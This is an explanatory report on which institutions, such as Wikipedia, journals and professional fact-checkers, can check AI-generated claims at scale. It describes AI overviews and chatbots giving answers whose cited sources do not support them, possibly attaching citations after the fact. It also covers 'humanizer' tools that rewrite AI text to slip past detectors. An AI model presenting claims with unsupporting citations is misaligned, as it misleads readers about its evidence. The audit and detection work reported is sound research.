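# Which institutions could check AI-generated claims at scale

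## What checking a claim involves, and what cheap generation changes

Most readers can check very little of what they read, so they rely on institutions to do some of the checking. Encyclopedia editors demand a citation for a disputed sentence. Fact-checkers call the ministry that supposedly published a figure. Scholars review one another's papers before journals publish them, librarians record which books exist and who wrote them, and credit rating agencies grade borrowers whose accounts few lenders will ever inspect. These institutions developed when only people could write the material being checked. Large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini, now write articles, references, reviews and answers in seconds, and their prose reads equally well whether or not the content is correct.

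It is an open question which existing institutions could check claims that arrive at that rate, and how well. The candidates also include some newer arrangements: provenance standards, which attach a signed record of origin to a photograph or file; notes that users of social platforms write and rate beneath one another's posts; and mathematical proofs that a computer checks line by line. The candidates do quite different kinds of checking.

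### Verification, authentication and transparency

A claim is a single statement that can be true or false, whoever or whatever wrote it. Verifying a claim means finding out whether it is true, or whether evidence supports it. Authenticating an item means finding out where it came from and whether anyone has altered it. People often confuse the two. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton report that grew out of a June 2026 workshop of journalists, researchers and technologists, illustrates the difference with a photograph of a missile remnant outside a school in Israel. With enough work, an investigator can establish that a camera took the picture and that nobody doctored it. That doesn't establish whether the metal came from an Iranian missile, or whether it fell at the school on the day in question. New York Times journalists had to consult experts about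 the fragment to settle those questions. Conversely, a faked picture may illustrate an event that did take place.

Schellmann and colleagues add transparency, by which they mean letting the audience see how a producer of information worked and what interests lay behind it. A newsroom does this when it prints a box on how it reported a story or links to the documents. Transparency doesn't establish any fact by itself, but it can save the next checker a lot of searching.

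Checkers can verify a cited claim at different depths. An existence check confirms that the source exists and that the citation describes it correctly. A support check involves reading the source to see whether it backs the claim. The source may still be wrong, and finding that out takes evidence from elsewhere. Each step generally takes more work than the one before. According to the Princeton group, the last step is also getting harder, because the websites, public records and voices on the phone that reporters once checked claims against may now be fabricated too. Dismissing a true report, meanwhile, takes almost no effort, since anyone can call it machine-made. This advantage to the dishonest is called the "liar's dividend".

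An institution can check a claim, a document, a source's track record or an item's origin, and this choice largely determines how its workload grows. A fact-checker who checks individual claims has to do the full work again for each one. Referees and librarians both check documents, but a referee spends hours judging a paper's whole argument, while a librarian confirms in minutes that a book exists and that the catalogue describes it correctly, without assessing the contents. A rating agency assesses a source, so one assessment covers everything the source issues but gives a reader no information about any particular item. Ratings of AI models have the same limitation. Checking origin takes the least work per item, because software can attach and read signed records for millions of files without anyone looking at what the files depict.

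### Why the cost of writing used to help

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026), a position paper on scientific publishing, argues that the difficulty of writing papers used to filter out some bad work. A plausible paper required expertise, data and long revision, which deterred many careless or dishonest authors, though not all. Peer review, citation and journal prestige developed under these conditions, and they worked as well as they did partly because the difficulty of writing limited the volume of bad work. The paper argues that AI has lowered the generation cost (what it takes to produce one plausible item) far more than the verification cost (what it takes to check one). Referees may therefore fall behind even if they are as diligent as before.

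Ma states the limit in words; in symbols it is

V × c ≤ K

where V is the number of items that arrive in a given period, c the hours it takes to check one properly, and K the hours that all the checkers together can spare. Suppose a field receives 1,000 papers a month and each needs four hours. It needs 4,000 hours of refereeing. If submissions triple and the referees do not, either each paper gets an hour and twenty minutes or two papers in three go unread. Some institutions have responded by refusing material. In October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, the preprint archive, stopped accepting survey articles that had not already passed peer review, since AI had made surveys so quick to write. The rule spares the archive's moderators and leaves the checking with the referees.

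c stays high because a reader judging whether a paper's conclusions hold has to find its main claims, find the evidence for each, recover assumptions that the author never wrote down, and check whether the evidence is strong enough. The author had most of this structure in mind but flattened it into prose, so every reader has to rebuild it separately. (Ma proposes that authors also publish the structure, as "blueprints".) An AI-written paper may never have had such a structure, so a referee can spend hours looking for an argument that doesn't exist.

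Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the same reasoning to the whole economy. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge quickly lower the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time and experience. They call the widening distance between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check the "measurability gap". This gap would explain why chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first, because a person can judge any of them in seconds. Work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify is dangerous because each firm gains by deploying unchecked output while others bear part of the risk.

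They also give a reason to expect K to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing the routine version for some years, and AI is taking that over. So the supply of competent checkers could fall just as demand rises. This is all theory, and the pessimistic conclusion depends heavily on the premise that humans will still do the verification.

### Would better AI restore the balance?

Ma doubts it, for two reasons. First, nobody has to use better models well. Paper mills (businesses that sell fabricated papers), citation farms and authors in a hurry gain from anything that passes the filter, and they can keep using cheap, unreliable systems however good the best ones become. Second, a better generator lets one person produce many more items at almost no extra cost, but someone has to apply a better checker to each item in turn. Checking a complicated scientific claim is also harder to split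 into parallel pieces than writing a plausible one.

The point about bad actors seems hard to refute. The one about scale is more doubtful, because much checking can be split into small tasks. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested how faithfully the AI-written summaries above Google's search results reflect the pages they cite. They had one language model break the summaries into 98,020 separate claims and compare each with the text of the cited pages. At five minutes a claim, a person would have needed about 8,200 hours, or four working years. Two human annotators re-examined 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. The model was weaker at finding the claims, and missed about one fact in six in a sample of 100 summaries.

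That support check starts with the evidence already supplied. Checking whole manuscripts is a different task, and *The Verification Bottleneck*, a paper on managing trust in science after AI, reports that AI systems find only 21% of the errors in them. That figure has probably risen as models have improved. Catalini and colleagues raise a problem that would remain even with better models. An AI checker and an AI author share much of their training, so the checker is apt to miss the mistakes the author makes, and a clean result then inspires more confidence than it should. Even so, they expect "observability" tools, which condense an AI agent's behaviour into signals that an expert can read quickly, to lower the cost of human checking.

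So the disagreement is about how much of verification consists of comparing a sentence with a text the checker already has. AI has greatly reduced the work this takes. It has done less to reduce the work of rebuilding an argument or finding out what fell on a school, and a determined forger can add to that work.

### What happens when the mix changes

Making claims easier to generate changes the proportion of good ones as well as the total number. A check that worked well on the old mix can therefore work badly on the new one, even if the check itself stays the same.

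Suppose a journal's check passes 80% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones (its false pass rate). If the journal receives 1,000 papers, of which 900 are sound, it publishes 720 sound papers and 20 unsound ones, so about 3% of what it publishes is unsound. Now suppose AI adds 2,000 papers, all of them unsound, which is an extreme assumption that simplifies the arithmetic. Only 30% of the 3,000 submissions are sound. The check still passes 720 sound papers, but it also passes 420 unsound ones, so about 37% of what the journal publishes is unsound.

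In general, if p is the share of submissions that are sound, s the share of sound items that pass and f the false pass rate, then

unsound share of what passes = f(1 − p) / [s·p + f(1 − p)]

With s = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the unsound share of papers that pass is 0.02 / 0.74, or 2.7%, when p is 0.9, and 0.14 / 0.38, or 36.8%, when p is 0.3. Whatever the value of p, passing the check divides the odds that a paper is unsound by s/f, which is four here. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 36, and odds of 7 to 3 become 7 to 12. To bring the unsound share back to 2.7% when p is 0.3, while still passing 80% of the sound papers, the journal would need a false pass rate below 1%, about a twentieth of its current rate.

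The false pass rate, f, is also unlikely to stay constant, because referees with a third of the time per paper will miss more. If it doubled to 40%, more than half of the printed papers would be unsound. However, the formula doesn't depend on who wrote the items. If AI sped up careful authors' sound work as much as careless authors' unsound work, p would not change and the journal would face only the extra workload.

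### How often AI answers are wrong or badly sourced

A realistic value of p for AI output depends on what "sound" means and who measures it. Google's AI Overviews are a good example because more than two billion people see them, and two 2026 audits of them differ a good deal.

Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches on Google over 40 days in March and April 2026 and got an AI overview for 13.7% of them. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims in these overviews. They contradicted the claim or conflicted with one another in 4.1% of cases, and did not address it in 7.0%. About half of the searches concerned sport, where a good source usually states the fact outright.

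Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested harder material in *Does the Citation Matter?* In September 2026 they put 3,611 health questions from HealthBench to Google. HealthBench is a set of realistic medical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. AI overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions. The team estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements they could test, with a confidence interval from 45% to 69%. A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation. One overview told a parent whose child had bumped their head to keep the child awake, though none of the cited pages advised this.

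The topic alone can't explain a gap as wide as 89% to 57%. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if the pages backed it in broader terms. Agnoli and colleagues used a smaller AI classifier that was stricter than people. On a sample of 100 statements, it disagreed with the human coders 19 times, and in 16 of those cases the humans had found support that it missed. They corrected for this, which is partly why the interval is so wide. The difference matters to anyone planning a check because, in the formula above with the same 80% and 20%, 3% of the claims that pass are unsupported when the starting share is 89%, and 16% when it is 57%.

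Whether a source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. At the request of the New York Times, the AI company Oumi ran a set of factual questions with known answers through Google Search. In early 2026, about 91% of the AI overviews it could assess gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully backed by their sources. According to The Decoder, the share of correct answers in the same test that a reader could not confirm from the links rose from 37% to 56% after Google moved to a newer model. Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches and that some of the reference answers were wrong. Oumi builds and sells tools for this kind of checking. It compared the overviews only with the passages Google had linked to, so its figures may understate how many were supported.

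In the health audit, too, how well the citations supported an overview had no relation to its grade, which GPT-4.1 assigned using physicians' criteria. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest. Most of the marks lost for accuracy were for omissions, but of the 2,065 overviews for which physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% made such a claim. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may answer largely from its training and attach sources afterwards, although their data cannot show this. If they are right, checking whether the cited sources support AI answers would reject many true statements and offer little protection against false ones.

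Both of those audits relied on AI graders. In the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters marked 2,709 answers from four chatbots to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of answers, serious sourcing faults in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. The answers date from May and June 2025 and came from free versions of models that have since been replaced. Among the answers the BBC marked, the share with flaws had already fallen from 51% to 37% since its previous round. The broadcasters also have a stake in how chatbots treat their journalism, which may have made them strict about sourcing.

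Chatbots are also difficult to check because they can answer the same question differently each time. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, but others presented outdated rules as current, and a few models contradicted themselves over time. A correction to a newspaper article reaches everyone who opens it afterwards, but a chatbot composes each answer anew, so a checker's verdict on one answer may not hold for the next person who asks.

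## Encyclopedias

Volunteers do nearly all the checking on Wikipedia, mostly after publication. Anyone can edit almost any page, and the change usually appears at once. An error stays until somebody notices it, so Wikipedia's capacity to check claims depends on how many pages its volunteers look at and how closely they read. Britannica pays editors to review articles before publication.

### How a sentence gets in and stays in

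In December 2025 an editor wrote on English Wikipedia that the Seattle rock band Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to sign with a major label when it joined A&M Records in 1989. Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires a citation for any statement that somebody has challenged or is likely to challenge. The source must contain the information explicitly, and an editor may not combine two sources to reach a conclusion that neither states. The editor who adds a statement must supply the source. Any other editor may remove an uncited statement, and nobody should put it back without a citation. Once the first editor has offered a source in good faith, an editor who still wants to remove the statement has to explain the problem.

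A sentence that meets this rule has support, but it may still be false. A band member's memory of the signing doesn't count as a source, but a respected newspaper's report with the wrong date would. An older version of the policy gave the threshold as "verifiability, not truth". The rule suits anonymous volunteers because they can usually agree on what a page says about 1989, even when they can't settle what happened that year. It also means that Wikipedia can't be much more accurate than its sources, so the policy favours peer-reviewed work, established publishers and reputable newspapers. It largely excludes self-published pages and rules out Wikipedia itself and any site that copies it.

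Even checking whether a source supports a sentence takes judgement. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Exploration of automated verifiability checks* is the public work log of a project at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. A researcher there splits the Soundgarden sentence into four claims: the band signed with A&M, it did so in 1989, A&M is a major label, and few grunge bands had signed to one before. A source could easily confirm only three of the four. The first fifty sentences in the researcher's sample averaged 4.5 claims each, so the share of sentences that pass depends a good deal on how strict the reader is.

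On English Wikipedia, who checks a claim depends on where it appears. People with accounts less than four days old or with fewer than ten edits must submit a new article as a draft, which a volunteer reviews. Other people's new articles go live and join a queue for patrollers. Wikipedia asks search engines not to list these articles until a patroller approves them or 90 days pass, so an article can become searchable without review. People can edit most existing articles without approval. Patrollers scan a feed of recent changes, editors follow pages they care about, and either can revert a change with a click.

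This attention is uneven. *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon* (Baker and Al Sawadi, 2026) compared 40 English articles on quiet topics with 40 on controversial ones and found far fewer reverts on the quiet ones. The number of reverts can't show whether quiet articles attract fewer bad edits or have fewer people watching them.

A Wikipedia editor who doubts a sentence but doesn't want to delete it can warn readers by tagging it "citation needed" or "failed verification". In 2006 Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, urged editors to remove unsourced statements aggressively rather than just tag them. Editors have mostly not followed that advice, and much of the checking remains undone. According to the *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026), more than 550,000 English articles, about one in thirteen, contained at least one "citation needed" tag in September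 2025.

Removing a whole page takes longer, because editors normally discuss a deletion for seven days. Wikipedia's policy *Criteria for speedy deletion* lists the narrow cases, such as obvious vandalism, in which an administrator may delete a page without discussion.

### How accurate the articles are

The best-known test of encyclopedias' accuracy dates from December 2005, when the journal *Nature* sent experts pairs of science articles, one from Wikipedia and one from Britannica, without telling them which was which. In 42 usable pairs, the experts counted 162 errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four and three per article. They found four serious errors in each encyclopedia. Britannica replied in March 2006 with a paper, *Fatally Flawed*, complaining that *Nature* had sent reviewers excerpts instead of whole articles, had taken some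 of the text from other Britannica publications, and had not checked the reviewers' criticisms. *Nature* refused to retract. Both encyclopedias have changed too much for the numbers to apply today. *Nature* asked experts whether the articles were right, whereas newer studies mostly check whether cited sources support the claims, which costs less.

Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to split 1,485 Wikipedia biographies into small claims and compare each with the text of its publicly accessible cited sources. The model judged 26.5% of the claims unsupported. It also found that 19.3% of the claims in the opening sections had no support in the rest of the article.

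Some of these claims may have had support elsewhere. Editors often put one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it, and many articles rely on books that the model couldn't open. The human annotators in the pilot agreed with one another moderately (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and agreement between the model and the annotators was about the same.

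Alaexis, a volunteer editor who maintains a citation checker, gives a much lower figure in the tool's guide, *AI Source Verification*: one genuine accuracy problem for every 20 to 50 references checked. The two estimates may be compatible, because Walden and colleagues counted every small detail missing from the source, while a volunteer counts mistakes that seem worth fixing.

### The Wiki Education audit

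Wiki Education is a non-profit that helps university classes write for Wikipedia, and it brings in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia. In the first half of 2025, its staff saw more and more text that looked AI-generated. Sage Ross, its chief technology officer, ran every new article its participants had written since 2022 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram flagged 178 of the 3,078 articles, or 5.8%. All of them were written after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and the proportion flagged rose each term. About half the staff then spent a month checking the 178 articles against their sources.

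Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that the organization expected to find invented references, but only 7% of the flagged articles, about a dozen, had any. More than two-thirds, about 120 articles, cited real, relevant sources that did not contain the information credited to them. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem. Checking only whether the sources existed would therefore have caught about a dozen articles and missed more than a hundred.

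Wiki Education staff moved recent articles back to draft pages, cut others down to a few lines, and proposed deleting the ones they couldn't save. Volunteers then cancelled some of the proposed deletions. Wiki Education thinks the cleanup took far longer than the students had probably spent writing. It also expects verifying an AI-written article to take its staff much more time than researching and writing the article themselves.

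The audit has no comparison group because staff read only the flagged articles, so nobody knows how many of the other 2,900 would have failed the same test. Staff also knew that every article they read had been flagged. People who write without AI misread sources too, and a few measurements suggest how often.

A Wikimedia researcher checked 51 claims by editors with fewer than ten edits. The cited sources fully supported about 30% of the claims, partly supported 25% and did not support another 25%. The rest cited foreign-language or unreachable pages. Some of these newcomers may have used chatbots. The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported on a blind test of WikiCrow, an AI system that writes articles about human genes from scientific papers. Experts found that 24.9% of the sampled statements in the ordinary Wikipedia articles had citations that did not support them,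 compared with 13.5% in WikiCrow's articles.

| Text | Who judged it | What failed the support check |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia biographies (Walden and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini | 26.5% of claims with accessible sources |
| Wikipedia gene articles (The Signpost) | Experts, blinded | 24.9% of statements |
| WikiCrow's AI-written gene articles (The Signpost) | Experts, blinded | 13.5% of statements |
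| New editors' claims, December 2025 (Wikimedia Phabricator) | One researcher | About 25% of claims, and another 25% in part |
| Student articles flagged as AI-written (Wiki Education) | Staff who knew of the flag | Over two-thirds of articles; in most, nearly every cited sentence |

The units differ, but "nearly every cited sentence" is much worse than any other row, so the missing baseline makes the size of the gap more uncertain than its direction. WikiCrow's result suggests that the trouble comes more from how people used the chatbots than from machine writing itself. WikiCrow searches the literature and writes from what it finds. A student who asks a chatbot for an encyclopedia article may get what Agnoli and colleagues suspected in Google's health overviews, which is text from the model's memory with sources added afterwards.

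From autumn 2025, Wiki Education ran participants' edits through Pangram in near real time and emailed anyone whose text was flagged. That term, 5% of its 6,357 new editors put flagged text into live articles, compared with the roughly 25% it had expected from the earlier trend. Wiki Education's July follow-up, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), puts the share of flagged content in its student programme at just above 10%, down from a peak in spring 2025. When Pangram flags text in a live article, staff remove it and ask the author to quote the source paragraph that supports each claim. If the author can, the text may be restored. The person who added the text therefore has to do the work of showing that its sources support it.

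The falling rate could mean that students are pasting less chatbot text or that they are disguising it better. Wiki Education concedes that it has no good way to count the AI text that Pangram misses.

### What the detector gets wrong

Pangram rarely flags human prose. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that it flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. At that rate, it would have produced less than one false alarm across Wiki Education's 3,078 articles, so nearly all of the 178 it flagged probably did contain machine-written text. A team that includes Princeton researchers also ran the detector on student edits made from 2015 up to ChatGPT's launch, and it classed all of them as human. Pangram provides its service to Wiki Education for free, but the test on web pages also found few false alarms. Lists of references and outlines did cause false alarms,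 and Wiki Education now removes them before running the detector.

Pangram's miss rate is less certain. In the same web study, it caught 71% of machine-written texts in languages other than English. Results conflict on "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI text so that detectors pass it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation by Jabarian and Imas, in which Pangram made almost no errors even on humanized text. But *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that the high scores Pangram gave to AI-written academic text largely disappeared after humanizing. The tests may have used different rewriting tools and different versions of the detector. Someone trying to deceive can try several tools and submit whatever passes, so it is safer to plan around the worse result.

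Detectors also struggle with text that mixes human and AI writing, and a Wikipedia article usually has many authors. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes a French journal article that Pangram rated 93% human, although the article openly credits many passages to ChatGPT. In the paper's other trials, identical sentences were classified differently when the text around them changed. *TSM-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on tasks that editors give to AI, such as continuing a paragraph, and average accuracy fell by 10 to 40% compared with earlier benchmarks.

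These errors also limit any estimate of how much AI text Wikipedia contains. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff used two detectors set to wrongly flag 1% of older articles. The detectors flagged more than 5% of the English articles created in August 2024. The researchers considered this a lower bound, and the figure is now more than two years old.

Wiki Education used an AI-text detector to cut the number of articles to read from 3,078 to 178. The detector can't assess whether a sentence is true, or even whether its source supports it, but this approach worked because people who paste in chatbot text seldom seem to check it.

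### Faster ways to remove text

Wikipedia editors have responded to AI-generated articles with a series of rules that make removal easier. In August 2025, they let administrators delete some AI-written pages without the usual discussion, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*. One editor argued that Wikipedia needs to delete bogus articles as quickly as people can produce them. The rule, G15, covers pages with unmistakable signs that nobody reviewed the AI's output, such as a chatbot's reply to its user left in the text, or references that don't exist or make no sense.

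Wikipedia editors need strong evidence to delete a page as AI-generated. According to *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the clean-up, editors must first rule out typing errors and dead links, and neither a single bad citation nor a high detector score is enough. The page's author can contest the deletion.

Under a stricter guideline of 24 November 2025, editors were not supposed to use language models to generate new articles from scratch. On 20 March 2026 editors replaced it with a ban on using the models to generate or rewrite any article content. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and an overwhelming majority agreed. The German edition had adopted its own ban the month before, with a majority of almost two-thirds. Under the English rule, editors may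 still accept basic copyedits that a model suggests for their own writing, after reviewing them, and use models to translate articles from other Wikipedias.

Ellia Lebleu, who proposed the ban and co-founded the volunteer group WikiProject AI Cleanup, worried about autonomous software as well as careless people. Earlier that month, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited others. An AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day", Lebleu told Adair. At least one veteran editor thought the ban was too lenient.

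The ban is hard to enforce against people who don't disclose their AI use, because some people naturally write like a chatbot. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* notes that editors may not reject text for its style alone and should check whether it meets the content policies. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing warns that odd formatting and excessive bold type are only clues, and that tidying them up without checking the sources makes the real problem harder to find.

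When the clean-up volunteers find a suspicious sentence, they open its source, look up who added it, and go through that person's other recent contributions. In an article on a beetle, *Estola albosignata*, they found AI-written passages citing German and French works. The works were real but off topic, and the French one was about a different creature.

Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, in force by June 2026, saves the most labour. It applies when editors have established that someone has a history of adding AI text and that person has since been blocked or stopped editing. Other editors may then revert that person's additions without reading them if the timing and pattern match the edits already identified as AI-written. They may also propose deleting pages that the person wrote almost alone. If nobody objects within five days, an administrator checks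 that the conditions hold and deletes the page. Anyone may restore the material after reviewing all of it and its sources, but must take responsibility for the result.

This makes c, the checking time per item in the earlier formula, very small for the person removing the text, because editors assess the contributor once and apply the verdict to hundreds of edits. They lose some sound material, but the support check is now done by volunteers who want to keep a passage and no longer by those who want to remove it.

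Since 24 September 2026, English Wikipedia's visual editor has also warned people who paste in a long enough passage carrying hidden source information from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek. They can still keep the text, but the software then asks for a reason. Retyping the passage or passing it through another program would presumably avoid the warning, so it mainly helps people who didn't know the rule.

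### Software that checks citations

Checking references takes up much of the time that Wikipedia volunteers spend reviewing drafts, so several people have tried to automate it. Alaexis's tool fetches the cited page, gives it to a language model along with the sentence that cites it, and returns a verdict with an explanation. It finds about 70% of the citations that don't support their sentence and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of those that do.

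At those rates, most of the tool's alerts may be false when few references are bad. If 30 of 1,000 references are bad, in line with the estimate of one in 20 to 50, the tool finds 21 of them and may raise up to 145 false alarms, so only about one alert in eight is real. Among 1,000 citations by new editors, of which perhaps 250 are bad, it would find 175 and raise about 112 false alarms, so about three alerts in five would be real. The tool is therefore far more useful on newcomers' edits than on long-established articles.

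Software also can't read many of the sources, including books and paywalled journals, which are often the best ones. In the Wikimedia test, about 10% of new citations had no web address or no clear claim attached. About 25% of the sites blocked automated reading, and another 10% or so returned a page without usable text. The researcher concluded that almost half of citations would get no verdict.

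Volume is a smaller obstacle. English Wikipedia received 78,460 edits in December 2025 that added a citation through the visual editor. If software could assess half of them, it would handle about one a minute. The researcher found that even a fairly small open model gave sensible explanations, though it tended to reject sentences over minor details missing from the source. In volunteer benchmarks that Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Signal] Identify cases where reference does not support published claim* links to, Claude did best, with the open models close behind. These tests were small, and the models have improved since. The software had hardly spread when the researchers compared notes in spring 2026, and Alaexis counted 14 active users.

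### Sources that go bad later

A citation can pass the support check and later become unreliable when a journal retracts the paper. Haohan Shi and colleagues (2025) traced about 1,200 citations of retracted papers on English Wikipedia. They classed roughly seven in ten as problematic, because an editor had added them before the retraction or afterwards without mentioning it. These citations stayed uncorrected for a median of more than three and a half years. Articles that drew more human attention were corrected sooner, while citations of papers that scholars cited heavily took longer to correct.

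The journals had announced these retractions and databases list them, so no one had to find a hidden error. A program could compare Wikipedia's references with such a list every night. The delay therefore mostly reflects how rarely anyone rereads a reference once it is in place, rather than how well volunteers judge evidence.

### An encyclopedia written by AI

Elon Musk's xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, which its Grok model had written or adapted from Wikipedia. Readers can propose corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects. This avoids queues and dependence on volunteers, but it leaves no reviewer who could catch the kinds of errors Grok tends to miss.

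Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared nearly all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia. Grokipedia's articles were much longer, but much of their content closely followed Wikipedia's. They also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have blacklisted, with dozens of citations to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars. The study did not measure how many of Grokipedia's statements are false. Wales, who has an obvious interest in the comparison, called Grokipedia a "cartoon imitation" of an encyclopedia (Sen and Strumpf, 2026, *Wikipedia Founder Sees No Threat From Musk's Grokipedia*).

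### When AI systems learn from Wikipedia and write for it

Language models train on Wikipedia, and chatbots consult it while answering. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) summarises a September 2026 panel at which Ross observed that chatbots pick up new edits quickly, so even obscure articles have become targets for people promoting a product or a cause. Some of the students' flagged text was AI writing already in the articles they were editing.

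An error in an article could therefore end up cited to a source that copied it from that article. For example, a chatbot produces a wrong date, and an editor pastes it into an article without a citation. Another AI system reads the article and repeats the date on an automated news site. Later, someone finds the news site and adds it as the missing citation. The sentence now passes the support check, because the source does contain the date. Wikipedia had this problem before chatbots, when journalists copied from it, and its policy already forbids citing publications that rely on Wikipedia. But editors can apply that rule only if they can see the copying, and AI systems paraphrase well enough to hide it.

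AI-written sources are common. The Pew Research Center analysis *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) found signs of AI writing in one in ten of 10,000 web pages sampled in July 2026. The French technology publication Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated, and Wikipedia contains more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them, according to LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026). Many of these references may support true statements, and they don't show that any error has passed between Wikipedia and AI-generated text and returned to where it started. The estimated influence of language models on the articles themselves is still small, at about 1% in certain categories, according to *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang et al., 2026).

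Next's list lets editors settle every citation to a site with one decision, instead of reading 30,000 references one at a time. Editors would still have to replace the references they remove, and there may be fewer people to do it. Visits by AI bots are growing while human traffic has fallen by 8%, according to *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*. Wales called the fall "meaningful" but "not a disaster", since donations pay for the site. However, Wikipedia recruits its editors from its readers, and someone who gets the answer from a chatbot never sees the "edit" button.

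## Professional fact-checkers

Fact-checkers are journalists and researchers who pick statements already in circulation, investigate them one at a time, and publish a verdict with the evidence. They have to find out whether a claim is true, whereas a Wikipedia editor can stop once a reliable source supports the sentence. Most fact-checkers work for small non-profits, and about a third work for commercial news outlets.

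### From claim to verdict

In 2022 Americans were sharing a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise. Their salaries hadn't changed since 2009, though the 2022 spending bill had increased the budgets for running their offices. Snopes and PolitiFact, two American fact-checking sites, each checked a version of the claim.

Professional fact-checkers first choose which claims to check. According to *How we fact check* by Full Fact, a British charity, it gives priority to claims that could do the most harm, such as those that have spread widely online or that a party's candidates keep repeating. Readers can suggest claims to Full Fact, but it doesn't promise to check them. PolitiFact's reporters look through speeches, media reports and public appearances for statements that sound dubious or interesting.

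The checker then works out what the claimant meant, including any unstated assumption, since an accurate number can support a misleading point. Where possible, the checker asks the claimant for a source. With an online rumour, there is often nobody to ask, so the checker looks for the earliest version. Nobody publishes evidence against an event that someone has just made up, so often the best a checker can do is show where the story started. One AFP check listed in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) traced accusations of voter fraud in New York's mayoral election to a piece of satire.

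Full Fact then checks records, preferring data tables and legal documents to press releases. It looks for at least two sources for the central claim unless only one exists. For the pay claim, the obvious record is the official salary table. When staff don't know the subject, they consult experts, and the article explains who those experts are.

At PolitiFact, the reporter proposes a rating on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and three editors decide by majority, as PolitiFact staff explained at a public event. PolitiFact rated the pay claim "Mostly False" because of the office budgets, while Snopes rated it "False". Full Fact puts a short written conclusion at the top of its articles instead of a rating. Its writers pass each draft back and forth with a reviewer and then a subeditor until everyone is satisfied, according to Full Fact's *From deepfakes to conspiracy theories*.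 After publication, Full Fact asks the politician or newspaper to correct the record.

### A code that lets others repeat the check

About 180 organizations have signed the code of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which belongs to the Poynter Institute, an American non-profit that teaches journalism. Independent assessors judge each applicant against 31 criteria. *The commitments of the Code of Principles* requires signatories to identify the source of all significant evidence, with links where possible, so that readers can replicate the work. Signatories must also prefer primary sources, set out evidence on both sides, apply the same standard whoever made the claim, and correct their mistakes openly. Organizations can't join if a state or political party controls their editorial work.

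The rule on sources makes the second check much quicker than the first. A reader who doubts a verdict can open the salary table in a few minutes, although the fact-checker may have needed a day to work out which table to use. The rule helps less when the source is an interview with an expert, which is harder to repeat.

Assessors can review only a small share of fact-checkers' output. In 2023 an assessor for the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), which has its own code, read a random sample of six Full Fact checks and found that all of them followed the charity's published method. If one check in ten had broken the method, a sample of six would still have contained no violations about half the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). The assessor was also judging whether staff had followed the procedure, which is easier to establish than whether their verdicts were right.

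### How much they publish, and who pays

The *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), conducted for the Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre at Duke University, counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries on 1 June 2026. The number had risen from about 180 at the end of 2016 to a peak of 464 in 2024. During 2025, more than 30 projects stopped and only 10 started.

Many fact-checkers tag their articles with ClaimReview, a label that lets search engines recognize a fact check. *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025) counted about 38,000 tagged articles in the first five months of 2025, down from 40,500 in the same months of 2024. That pace comes to about 91,000 a year, or about four a week per project. The true total is probably higher, because not everyone uses the tag. The language model in Xu and colleagues' audit of Google made slightly more than 91,000 checks for a single study, although they were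 much less thorough.

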